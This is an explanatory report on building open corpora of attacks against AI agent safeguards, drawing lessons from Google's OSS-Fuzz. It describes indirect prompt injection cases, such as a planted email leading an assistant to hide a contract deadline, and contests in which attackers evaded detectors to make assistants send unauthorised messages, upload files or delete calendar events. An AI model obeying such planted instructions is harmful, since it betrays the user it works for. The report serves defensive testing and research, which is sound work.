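# Designing open community corpora of attacks against AI agent safeguards

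## What an attack corpus is and what it is used for

An attack corpus is a collection of attacks on AI systems, with what a tester needs to rerun them and score the results. It is open when people outside the organisation that keeps it can add attacks and use the collection to test or train their own defences. Companies, universities and government institutes have all contributed to such collections, and they differ considerably in how much they publish.

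The attacks discussed here target AI agents, which are language models that use tools, such as email, a browser or a code editor, to complete tasks for a user. An agent that goes wrong may have deleted files by the time anyone notices, whereas a chatbot would only have produced bad text. Developers therefore give agents safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop an agent from doing what its user or developer does not want. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes training models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. It also describes permission rules, such as requiring the agent to ask for confirmation before it sends an email or buys something. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes filters, including a detector that inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it and a separate classifier that blocks dangerous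 actions the model tries to take.

### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert the agent from the user's task. People often conflate the two, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes, but the attackers have different goals.

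*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of an injection. A user asks an assistant to check the inbox for urgent messages. One message looks like ordinary marketing, but its sender has added instructions for the assistant to mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user receives a tidy summary and misses the deadline, even though the sender never broke into the mailbox.

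Jailbreaks and injections call for different defences. A model can refuse a jailbreak. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that refusal is not an adequate response to an injection, because the user's request is legitimate and the agent still needs the honest material around the planted text. An assistant that stops work whenever an email looks odd blocks the attack but leaves the user's task undone. A proper test therefore checks, for each run, whether the attack achieved the attacker's goal and whether the agent completed the user's task.

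This also happens outside laboratories. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants.

### The parts of a corpus entry

A file containing only attack texts would be of little use, because the passage in the marketing email makes no sense without the mailbox, the request and the contract email. The entry below is based on the inbox case, with a placeholder in place of the attack text.

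| Part of the entry | In the inbox example |
|---|---|
| User's task | "Check my inbox for anything urgent" |
| Environment | A simulated mailbox, the assistant's tools and the conversation so far |
| Place the attacker controls | The body of one marketing email |
| Attack text | [attack text] |
| Attacker's goal | The assistant marks the contract email as read and omits it from the summary |
| Success check | A program looks for the action that marks the email as read; a language model scores whether the summary conceals it |
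| Record | Model and version, settings, active safeguards, date, outcome |

The attack text is the only part testers can swap without changing anything else, so they can run thousands of attacks in a single environment.

The success check deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A program that looks for a particular action gives a definite answer, but judging a piece of text is much less certain. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three openly available models. One kind, which translates the request into a language with little training data, was counted as successful on 96.0% of requests when the check only looked for the absence of refusal phrases, but on 2.7% when a language model judged whether the response gave a specific and convincing answer. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the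 models and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English, which partly explains the gap.

The record matters for a similar reason. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK* that every result depends on the combination of model, attack, defence, sample of prompts and judge, and that changing any of them can change the number. For example, Gray Swan, the security company that ran some of Anthropic's tests, discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier reports had let the models reason before acting, because a default setting had changed. In the corrected figures for one computer-use test, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 3.57% of attempts without thinking and 0.18% with it, a roughly twentyfold difference.

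The model's name may not identify the model that handled a request. Fable 5.1 hands some requests to older models, and in a browser test those requests accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Dates matter too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after the system card for version 5.1.

### Four uses

The most modest use of a corpus is as a regression test. After each change to a system, engineers rerun attacks that once worked to see whether an old weakness has survived or come back. The browser test just mentioned works this way. Professional red teamers (people authorized to attack a system to find its weaknesses) wrote attacks, which Anthropic developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and then ran on later models in 110 simulated environments. Against Fable 5.1, the attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without extra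 safeguards and in none with the company's strongest safeguards on. When an attack succeeds on a model or task other than the one it was made for, this is called transfer.

A corpus also lets a buyer, a regulator or a rival developer compare systems by running the same entries against each. A fair comparison is difficult because an attack tends to work best on the model it was developed against. Anthropic excludes models from its comparison on Gray Swan's benchmark if contestants targeted them while producing the attacks.

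Developers can also train a model on the entries so that it learns to resist attacks, which is called adversarial training. For an injection, as He and colleagues describe it, the developer places the attack text in a simulated task and adjusts the model until it ignores the planted instruction and finishes the user's job.

Finally, defenders can learn from a collection what attackers do. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts they gathered into 27 strategies, which are much easier to read than the individual texts. OpenAI searches for new strategies internally, aiming to ship fixes before outsiders start using those strategies.

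These uses conflict. Once a developer has trained a model on an attack, the model's resistance to that attack is weak evidence of its resistance to others. Testers therefore need a held-out set, meaning attacks they withhold from developers so that they can test a defence against attacks it was not developed on. Whoever runs a corpus has to decide early which entries are for developing defences and which are for testing them.

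### Why a small success rate matters

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reached the goal. Whether attempts or tasks are counted can change which model does better. In Anthropic's computer-use test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in all. With thinking on, five attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in the same scenario, and two succeeded against Fable 5.1, in different scenarios. Fable 5.1 therefore had the lower success rate by attempts (0.07% against 0.18%, a gap that Anthropic treats as noise), while Opus 5 had the lower rate by scenarios (one of 14 against two of 14).

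Small rates per attempt can hide large risks, because attackers may try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks on the most resistant model succeeded at a rate of *p* = 0.5% per attempt. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. After 1,000 attempts it passes 99%. An attacker can also spread the attempts across many victims. If the same email goes to a thousand inboxes and works on each assistant with probability 0.5%, the attacker should expect about five successes.

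Repeating a plain harmful request can be enough to get a harmful response, even without an attack technique. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests, unchanged, 100 times to Llama 2, an old open model. In their main test, the same requests had produced no successes under the stricter judge. Over 100 tries, half of them got at least one response that this judge counted as harmful.

Real attempts are not independent, however, so the formula can be badly wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks beat that model, since superseded, 4.7% of the time at one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula predicts 38% within ten, which is close, but 99% within 100. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes rates for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, of 3.1%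 at one attempt and 20.0% within 15, where the formula predicts about 38%.

The main reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. An average success rate of 0.5% might mean that each attempt has a 0.5% chance in every scenario, or that it has a 5% chance in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine. In the second case, 100 attempts at each scenario will almost certainly break the vulnerable one and none of the others, so about 10% of scenarios are broken rather than 39%. The five successes against Opus 5 resemble the second case, since they all occurred in one of the 14 scenarios. If all 2,800 attempts had had the same chance of success, we would expect successes in about four scenarios.

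Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this observation into a method for forecasting jailbreak success. They let the success probability vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests with no success after *N* attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α), where α is fitted to the data. A small α means that many requests are very hard to jailbreak, so the overall success rate rises slowly. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with about twelve for a simpler baseline. It also explains why the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. In one of the paper's comparisons, the attack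 that did worse on a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth.

Attempts can also depend on one another for reasons unrelated to soft targets. A hundred copies of one text, sent to a system that always answers the same way, amount to a single attempt, which is why *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends reporting how many distinct responses a test produced. Repetition also gives the defender more chances to notice the attack. Both effects can make the formula overstate the risk, but it can also understate the risk if the attacker adapts. A static attack is written in advance and run unchanged, while an adaptive attack is revised in light of the defence or the target's responses. An adaptive attacker may learn from each failure, so later attempts may well be better than early ones. The 39% is best taken as an illustration of how quickly small chances add up, not as a forecast or a bound.

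### What can be open, and what can go wrong

The word "open" can refer to four separate things about a corpus: the right to contribute, the test environment, the attack texts and the results. Dziemian and colleagues let the public enter their contest and published the environment and summary results, but held back most of the attack texts. Hong and colleagues assembled their collection themselves from 48 existing sources, then released everything: 445,752 pairs of jailbreak prompts and system instructions, the software for running tests, and 166,200 records of model responses to harmful requests. Anthropic published only the results of its internal browser test. Access can also be partial, as with testing on request, where an outsider learns how a model scored without seeing the attacks.

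One of three dangers to consider in these choices is overfitting to the corpus, where a defence does well on the collected attacks but not on new ones. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. He et al. suspect that training on thousands of rewordings of one strategy may fix only one weakness.

Publication may also help attackers. This help is called uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with a publication beyond what was already possible without it. A corpus that reprints a text attackers already share therefore gives them little uplift. The custom in software security for managing this problem is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the system's maker first and the public only after a fix or a deadline.

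The remaining danger is that rewards can encourage contributors to submit near-duplicates. Contributors may work for prizes, a place on a leaderboard or a bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. If a contest pays for each successful attack, someone who has found one trick that works may earn more by rewording it fifty times than by looking for another. The corpus then gains fifty entries that all use the same trick.

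## OSS-Fuzz: shared fuzzing for open-source software

Software testers also have to deal with near-duplicates, and one of their methods, fuzzing, discards most of them automatically. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs and watching for failures. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) traces it to an experiment in the early 1990s, when Miller and colleagues gave random strings to 88 programs and crashed over 24% of them.

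OSS-Fuzz is a free service that Google has run since 2016 to fuzz open-source software. Projects contribute the tests, Google supplies the computers, and most of the findings eventually become public. Its ten years of operation provide evidence on problems that an open attack corpus also has to solve.

### How a fuzzer finds new inputs

Take a program that opens image files. OSS-Fuzz uses coverage-guided fuzzing, in which the fuzzer keeps track of how much of the program's code it has reached. Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, describe the procedure, which would run like this for the image program:

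1. The tester supplies some seed inputs, here a few ordinary images. The fuzzer runs the program on each one and records which parts of the code ran.
2. The fuzzer picks an input from its pool and mutates it, for example by flipping a bit or increasing a number.
3. It runs the program on the mutated file and again records which code ran.
4. If the program fails, the fuzzer reports the error and the file that caused it.
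5. If the program does not fail but the file reached code that no earlier file had reached, the fuzzer adds the file to the pool. Otherwise it discards the file. Either way it returns to step 2.

Let *C* be the code covered so far and *c*(*x*) the code that runs on input *x*. The fuzzer keeps a harmless *x* only if *c*(*x*) includes code outside *C*, and then replaces *C* with *C* ∪ *c*(*x*). If a thousand mutated images all trigger the same code, the fuzzer adds at most one of them to the pool.

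Step 5 also lets the fuzzer build on partial progress. Suppose a bug appears only when four particular bytes have the right values, and the program checks them one after another. Guessing all four at once would take about 256^4 tries, or 4.3 billion. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first file that passes the first check, because that file runs new code, and then mutates it to pass the second. If it mutated only the relevant byte at each stage, it would need about 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries. Real fuzzers waste many mutations on other bytes, but they still need far fewer tries than guessing all four at once.

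A program may keep running after an error, such as reading past the end of a block of memory and exposing private data. Testers therefore build the program with sanitizers, extra checks that detect memory errors and undefined operations as they happen.

### From crash to public report

A fuzzer reaches a program through a fuzz target, a short function that passes the fuzzer's bytes to one part of the code, such as the routine that reads image headers. According to Google's *Architecture*, a project's maintainers or outside volunteers can write fuzz targets. *ClusterFuzz*, a 2019 Black Hat presentation on the system that runs the fuzzers, lists writing fuzz targets and fixing bugs as the only steps still done by hand.

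OSS-Fuzz builds each project once a day by default, and ClusterFuzz fuzzes the builds. When an input causes a failure, ClusterFuzz checks whether the bug has already been found, then shrinks the input to a smaller one that still causes the failure. It also searches the project's history for the change that introduced the bug, halving the range with each run, so searching 1,000 candidate changes takes about ten runs. ClusterFuzz files a private report, and after the developers change the code, it reruns the input to check the fix.

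According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, OSS-Fuzz has no good way to recognize duplicates among bugs that make a program run too long or use too much memory. It therefore files only one bug of each kind per fuzz target and waits until that bug is fixed before filing another.

Each report links to the crashing input, so anyone who can read the report can reproduce the bug. At first, only the contacts that the project has listed can read it, according to Google's *New project guide*. Google's *Ideal integration with OSS-Fuzz* warns that Google may be unable to share security bug reports with volunteers who wrote the fuzz target.

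Under Google's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines*, the report becomes public 90 days after notification, or when the fix is released if that comes sooner. Maintainers who have scheduled a patch for shortly after the deadline can get up to 14 more days. Google's documents differ on what happens after an early fix. According to the architecture page cited above, the report becomes public once ClusterFuzz has verified the fix, but an undated copy of Google's *Architecture* adds a 30-day wait, which Ding and Le Goues also saw in reports from 2020. The wait gives users time to install the fix before attackers can download the input.

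OSS-Fuzz treats harmless inputs differently. Google asks projects to keep their seed inputs under version control, so for open-source software they are usually public from the start. Only listed contacts can browse the current pool that the fuzzer built from those seeds, according to Google's *Accessing Corpora*, but outsiders can use a public version that is 30 days old, according to the *OSS-Fuzz guides* for Fuzz Introspector, a coverage analysis tool. Google doesn't restrict reusing or sharing any of these files.

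Coverage reports are public too. They do not show whether a piece of code contains a bug, so Google argues that they put nobody at risk. An attacker can still use them to find code that OSS-Fuzz has never tested.

When maintainers miss the deadline, attackers can download an input that triggers the unfixed bug. Ding and Le Goues examined 23,907 public bug reports and found that 22% of the bugs were still unfixed after a median of 437 days. Many of these were flaky, meaning that the input did not reliably reproduce the failure, but 2,464 were not. The study did not examine whether attackers exploited them. Maintainers fixed about 71% of all the reported bugs within the 90-day deadline.

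### What ten years of fuzzing found

Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* on results after the project's first five months. The table compares their figures with the count on Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, Ding and Le Goues's figures, and a 2023 total that Kato and colleagues quote.

| Date | Projects | Bugs | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | over 1,000 | 264 (potential) |
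| October 2020 | 316 | 23,907 | no separate total |
| 2023 | over 1,000 | 36,000 | over 10,000 |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | over 50,000 | over 13,000 |

By August 2025 the service was fuzzing 1,320 projects, according to Kato and colleagues.

The bug totals mix serious flaws with minor ones. In Ding and Le Goues's sample, 52% of bugs belonged to six types that mainly make a program crash or hang. Only 2% were buffer overflow writes, which write data into neighbouring memory and may let an attacker run their own code.

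Estimates of how quickly OSS-Fuzz catches a new bug vary widely. Ding and Le Goues found a median of five days from a bug's introduction to its detection, and another 5.3 days to the fix. Keller and colleagues, whom Kato and colleagues cite, found a median of 324 days from introduction to fix, even though fixes typically came within two days of detection. Ding and Le Goues's figures may be lower partly because they counted from the latest date on which the bug could have entered the code.

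Much of the benefit comes as soon as a project joins. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. The rate had dropped below 5% by the 26th session, and its median after that was 2.19%.

This decline could mean that the software has become safer, or that the fuzz targets have run out of bugs they can reach. The second possibility resembles overfitting to the corpus, since maintainers fix the bugs that existing tests can find, and those tests miss the rest. Writing new tests is one way to tell which explanation is right. In 2024, Google's researchers had a language model write additional fuzz targets and found 26 new vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose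 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. One had been present for two decades in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind most secure websites.

Google has since begun to automate the fixes as well. On 29 July, Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz would pass memory-safety bugs in C and C++ projects to CodeMender, a Google DeepMind AI agent that looks for the root cause and writes a patch. The system then checks that the patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's functionality tests. During the beta phase, Google engineers also review each patch, and projects can opt out. The announcement gives no figures for how many patches maintainers have accepted.

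In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 patch six complex vulnerabilities under a range of conditions. The models seldom closed every known route to exploitation without breaking something else, and some patches passed the tests but left the root cause in place. The cases were deliberately hard and the models were not Google's, so we can't infer from this how often CodeMender fails, but the result supports keeping the human review even when a patch passes the tests.

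### Bugs that survived years of fuzzing

In GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, a security researcher describes three projects that still contained serious flaws after years in OSS-Fuzz. The clearest case is GStreamer, which the GNOME desktop uses to play media files and make thumbnails. In December 2024, after OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing GStreamer for seven years, the researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. The project had only two active fuzzers, which covered around 19% of its code. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers, and the compression library bzip2 had 93% coverage.

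Poppler, which displays PDF files on Ubuntu, looked much better tested, with 16 fuzzers and about 60% coverage. However, OSS-Fuzz was not measuring coverage inside several libraries that Poppler depends on, so the fuzzer could not detect when an input reached new code there. The build also left out DjVuLibre, a library that handles an older document format and is installed by default with Ubuntu's document viewers. The researcher found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, and a colleague showed that an attacker could use it to take over a victim's computer once the victim opened a malicious file.

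Outside researchers were still finding vulnerabilities in Exiv2, a library that reads and edits image metadata, after it had been fuzzed for more than three years. GitHub says this is because testers concentrate on the code that reads files, where an attack is easiest to imagine, and neglect the code that writes them. Thumbnail generators and file converters may run the file-writing code without the user noticing.

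GitHub also blames false confidence. Some maintainers treat enrolment as a one-time task and assume that Google is protecting their project, even when the project no longer builds and OSS-Fuzz is not testing it. Kato and colleagues cite an analysis in which about 9.41% of OSS-Fuzz builds failed.

Fuzz targets also become less useful as the software around them changes. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) reports that about 5% of fuzz targets lose more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. Shirai and colleagues give the example of mbedtls, where the codebase grew while the amount of tested code stayed nearly constant over 2,247 coverage reports, so the tested share shrank.

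Google pays people to close gaps like these, though the payments did not fix GStreamer's coverage. In 2017 it offered projects $1,000 for joining and up to $20,000 for an ideal setup, including up to $5,000 for efficient fuzz targets with more than 80% coverage. Under its *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules*, Google also pays for improvements to existing projects and for ways to find new classes of vulnerability. Because the money rewards better tests, people gain little by submitting many versions of the same crash.

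Full coverage would not have been enough either. GitHub describes a function that a fuzzer ran 1,910 times, covering every line, without trying a particular input value that would have made it divide by zero. Coverage also gives little information about the order in which pieces of code run, which can matter when one piece changes data that another relies on. Other bugs appear only with an input larger than two gigabytes or after hours of running, so a fuzzer that gives each input a fraction of a second will not find them.

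### How far the comparison with agents holds

The simulated environment and its success check are an attack corpus's close counterpart to the fuzz target. Sharing these environments is probably more useful in the long run than sharing the attack texts. *ARVO* (2024), a dataset of reproducible vulnerabilities drawn from OSS-Fuzz, warns that such datasets go stale as researchers tune their tools to them, and calls for continuous updates. OSS-Fuzz has less of this problem because it keeps generating new inputs for the current version of the code.

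Coverage is much harder to measure for an attack corpus. The corpus can count techniques, as Dziemian and colleagues did when they sorted their contest entries into 27 strategies, but those are only the strategies contestants happened to try, and nobody knows how many exist. GStreamer's 19% is informative because the program's total number of lines can be counted. People also have to decide whether two attacks use the same strategy, whereas a fuzzer's coverage can be measured by running the program.

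There is also some evidence that coverage is a useful guide to finding bugs. Shirai and colleagues found that coverage rose in 52% of the fuzzing sessions that found a bug and in only 21% of the others. A count of attack strategies would need a similar test, to see whether corpora that add new strategies go on to expose more weaknesses than corpora that add the same number of rewordings.

Some of the ways to attack an agent can be counted. Suppose an assistant reads emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, and can send messages, delete files and make payments. Pairing each place where an attacker might plant text with each action the attacker might want gives nine combinations. A corpus of a thousand attacks that all use email covers at most three of them. Calendar invitations would then be like DjVuLibre, installed by default and never tested. A table of the combinations would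 expose such gaps, although, as with the division by zero, one failed attack in a cell does not show that the cell is safe.

This table cannot show the partial progress that makes fuzzing efficient. When an attack on an agent fails, testers usually record only the failure. They could also record, for example, whether the agent opened the planted text, began to follow it, or attempted the harmful action before a permission rule stopped it. An attack that got as far as the permission rule would be worth developing further, like the image file that passed the first of four checks.

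Another difference is that fuzzing can use a crash as evidence of a bug. Kilian and Ingram put OSS-Fuzz's false-positive rate near zero, although maintainers may not regard a slow response as a bug, and sometimes the fuzz target itself is at fault. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes an audit of 586 OSS-Fuzz fuzz targets that led to 53 proposed corrections and caught 14 false positives. Without a crash, people have to do far more checking. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

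A successful attack on an agent is most like a crash in fuzzing when a program can check for a definite action, such as a payment to the wrong account. When success depends on what the agent wrote, the result can depend on the judge, as it did in the jailbreak tests by Nguyen and colleagues.

Agents also behave far less repeatably than most software. ClusterFuzz usually ignores a failure that it cannot reproduce, and Ding and Le Goues classed only 13% of the reported bugs as flaky. An attack on an agent that works 0.5% of the time will probably fail in all of 100 independent reruns. A corpus that required reliable reproduction would therefore exclude attacks that are still dangerous when sent to thousands of inboxes. Shrinking an attack text is also harder, because testers would need hundreds of runs after each cut to check that it still worked. Duplicates are harder to spot as well, because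 a crash leaves a trace of where in the code it happened, but a successful injection does not show which weakness in the model it used. A corpus might borrow OSS-Fuzz's rule for bugs it cannot tell apart by accepting one attack for each combination of environment and attacker's goal, then accepting another after a fix.

That would require knowing when a fix has worked. A good software patch removes the faulty code, and the old crashing input then serves as a regression test. Some agent flaws can be fixed this way. If ordinary code prevents an assistant from paying an unapproved account, the wording of the attack no longer matters. But training the model to resist an attack usually only lowers the attack's success rate, and measuring the reduction takes many runs. Even if an attack fails in 600 independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, at the 95% confidence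 level. Those runs would also be weak evidence of how well the model resists a reworded version.

This makes OSS-Fuzz's disclosure rule difficult to copy. The 90-day limit would be easy to adopt, but OSS-Fuzz can publish sooner because ClusterFuzz can verify that a bug is gone. One developer may reduce the success rate of an attack on an agent to almost nothing while the same text still works on a competitor's model.

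## Collections that publish every attack

Several organisers have invited the public to attack a model and then published the attempts, including those that still worked, without waiting for anyone to fix the weaknesses. Two large early collections came from online contests in 2023, in which the targets were chatbots without tools.

### Two contests from 2023

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a game set in a bank. Each player protected an account by writing instructions that made GPT-3.5 Turbo reply "access granted" only to someone who entered a secret code. Other players tried to break in with text that the game inserted between two parts of the owner's instructions. A successful attacker stole part of the balance, and a successful defender earned a little money. The researchers released 126,808 attacks, of which 69,906 were distinct, and 46,457 defences. They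 left out only a few entries that broke the terms of service.

Soon after the launch, leading players were reusing old attacks on weakly defended accounts. The researchers responded by requiring anyone attacking a lower-ranked account to write under a restriction, such as using no vowels. Players also studied attacks on their own accounts and copied what worked. Over nine weeks, the most popular approach shifted from plain requests to a role-play scenario, and then to a rare piece of text that GPT-3.5 mishandled.

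*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition that collected more than 600,000 prompts from over 2,800 people competing for $37,500 in prizes. In each of ten challenges, contestants tried to make a model print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key. The organisers published 41,596 prompts from leaderboard entries, 83.2% of which worked, and 560,161 from a practice page, 7.7% of which worked.

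The rewards influenced which models people attacked. The organisers doubled the score for beating ChatGPT and set aside a separate prize for FLAN-T5. Contestants sent about five times as many prompts to ChatGPT as to GPT-3, and about four times as many to FLAN-T5. The organisers had expected GPT-3 to be the most popular target because it was the default and had fewer defences.

In both contests, the attacker typed directly into the model's prompt and won by making the model print certain words. Neither contest tested indirect prompt injections.

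### How LLMail-Inject worked

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) describes a contest, led by Microsoft researchers, that published every attack. Contestants wrote an email to a simulated user whose AI assistant could read the mailbox and send messages. They won if the assistant sent a particular word to a particular address without the user asking it to.

The contest had four levels. In the first two, the user asked for a summary of the two or ten latest emails, which always included the attacker's. In the third and fourth, the user asked about a topic, so the attacker's email had to rank among the ten that a mailbox search returned. The fourth also required the assistant to copy a profit forecast from another email into its message.

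The organisers tested four defences and a combination of them all:

- Spotlighting marks the emails as untrusted data and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them.
- Prompt Shield, a Microsoft classifier, looks for injections in the text alone.
- An LLM judge is a language model that the organisers prompted to look for injections.
- TaskTracker compares the internal activity of a language model before and after it reads the emails, to detect whether its task has shifted.

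With two target models, Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini, this made 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 sub-levels. Contestants knew which defence they faced and how it worked, so they could write adaptive attacks.

After each attempt, contestants learned whether the search had retrieved their email, whether the email had escaped detection, whether the assistant had tried to send a message, and whether that message had the right address and content. They could therefore build on partial success, much as a coverage-guided fuzzer does. The published data include these results for every submission.

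Teams scored more for hard targets. A sub-level lost 15% of its value each time another team solved it, and the first team to solve it received up to a third more than late ones. Without that bonus, a sub-level with three solvers was worth about 26 times as much as one with 23 (0.85^3 / 0.85^23). Teams earned nothing extra for solving the same sub-level twice, so they had no reason to reword a winning attack and resubmit it there.

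In the first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 621 people made 370,724 submissions. A second phase in March and April, with stronger defences and 24 sub-levels, drew another 218 people and 90,916 submissions. The 461,640 submissions include 208,095 different texts. Contestants often tried the same text on several sub-levels, and the organisers did not penalise repeats, partly because Phi-3 responded inconsistently.

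### What the defences stopped

Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions met every condition. About 180,000 emails reached the assistant undetected, but only 7,200 of them made it try to send a message, and about 3,000 of those attempts had both the correct address and the correct content. The assistant also processed the 183,000 emails that a defence had flagged, and it tried to send a message in response to 34,000 (19%) of them, compared with 4% of the undetected emails.

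Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this gap as a trade-off, in which disguising an attack makes it less likely to work on the model. Part of the gap may also exist because some contestants sent harmless emails to probe the detectors, and those would tend to pass undetected and trigger nothing.

The share of successful submissions is a poor measure of a defence, because teams often developed an attack on one sub-level and then reused it on others. The researchers therefore also counted how many of the teams that attempted a sub-level eventually solved it. The table gives this figure for GPT-4o-mini on the fourth level. The attempt counts in the table are averages across all levels in the first phase, and they include only teams that eventually succeeded.

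| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success | False alarms on 1,000 real emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60.0% | 89 | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not given | does not flag emails |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 4.0% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All combined | 16.6% | not given | 10.0% |

The combination was the strongest defence, but it flagged one in ten ordinary emails from Enron, an energy company whose correspondence researchers often use as test data. The organisers consider that rate too high for a real product without further tuning.

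In the second phase, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences switched on. The organisers had rewritten the LLM judge's instructions using attacks that fooled it in the first phase, and had built a blocklist from successful attacks. This is some evidence that collected attacks can improve defences, but the size of the effect is unclear because the organisers changed six things at once and contestants made only about a quarter as many attempts as in the first phase.

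The attacks also changed between phases. The original Prompt Shield caught 60.4% of the first-phase attacks that had made the assistant try to send a message, but only 42.5% of the second-phase ones. The original TaskTracker's catch rate rose from 76.1% to 89.6%. The second-phase attacks were harder for one defence to catch and easier for another, which is a reason to publish attacks collected against several defences.

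### Reusing the published attacks

The organisers released every submission, along with the contest software, the simulated emails and the instructions given to the models. They could not release Prompt Shield, so they published its verdict on each submission instead.

They then replayed the attacks on models that had not been in the contest, counting an attack as successful if the model tried to send the unauthorised message. The success rate was 58% against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5. It was 32% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injections, compared with less than 5% for attacks on older benchmarks.

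Those older benchmarks mostly combine a few attack templates with many scenarios, so SecAlign's low rates on them may partly reflect overfitting to the corpus. The tests also used different tasks and success checks, so the gap between 5% and 32% is not a measure of overfitting alone.

The attacks transferred to other kinds of agent too. When the researchers gave them unchanged to a simulated data-analysis assistant running on GPT-4o, 37% succeeded. They also had a language model rewrite successful attacks for new goals. Of the rewritten attacks, 28% made GPT-4o upload a file to the attacker and 45% made it delete a calendar event.

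In another test, GPT-5.4 sorted the successful second-phase attacks into twelve groups by technique and used these to write 500 new attacks. Ninety of them worked on GPT-5.4-mini and ten on GPT-5.2, without any revision after failures. Defenders can use this method to update an old test, and attackers can use it too.

The contest's organisers ran all these tests themselves, so the results show what the data can be used for but not how widely others have used them. The collection is also narrow, because the contest only asked for emails that make the assistant send a message. Focusing on one goal gave the organisers enough attacks to compare the defences on each sub-level, but the collection contains no attacks written for web pages or payments.

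### b3: publishing the weaker attacks

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) presents b3, a benchmark built from a similar contest, but withholds the contest's best attacks. The researchers worked mainly at Lakera, a security company whose online game Gandalf challenges players to trick a language model. For b3, they used a version of the game in which players attacked ten simulated agents, such as a coding assistant. Each test reproduces the agent's state when the model receives the attack, so it needs only one response from the model and, on some levels, a check by a judge.

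The game assigned each of 947 players to one of seven models and scored every attempt from 0 to 100. Players submitted 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 scored above 75, the threshold for success. The researchers then chose a much smaller set:

1. They reran every successful attack on all seven models.
2. They averaged each attack's scores across the models and repeated runs.
3. For each of the ten agents at each of three defence levels, they kept the seven attacks with the highest averages.

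This left 7 × 10 × 3 = 210 attacks, about 0.1% of the pool. Averaging across models favours attacks that transfer, so an attack that almost always worked on one model but failed on the other six would probably not be selected.

The public can download the simulated agents, the testing software and a weaker set of attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the public attacks score 0.18 on average, compared with 0.56 for the 210 that Bazinska and colleagues withheld. They withheld the stronger attacks to limit misuse and make it harder for developers to overfit to the benchmark. They were also contacting the affected model providers before releasing the data so the providers could patch their models.

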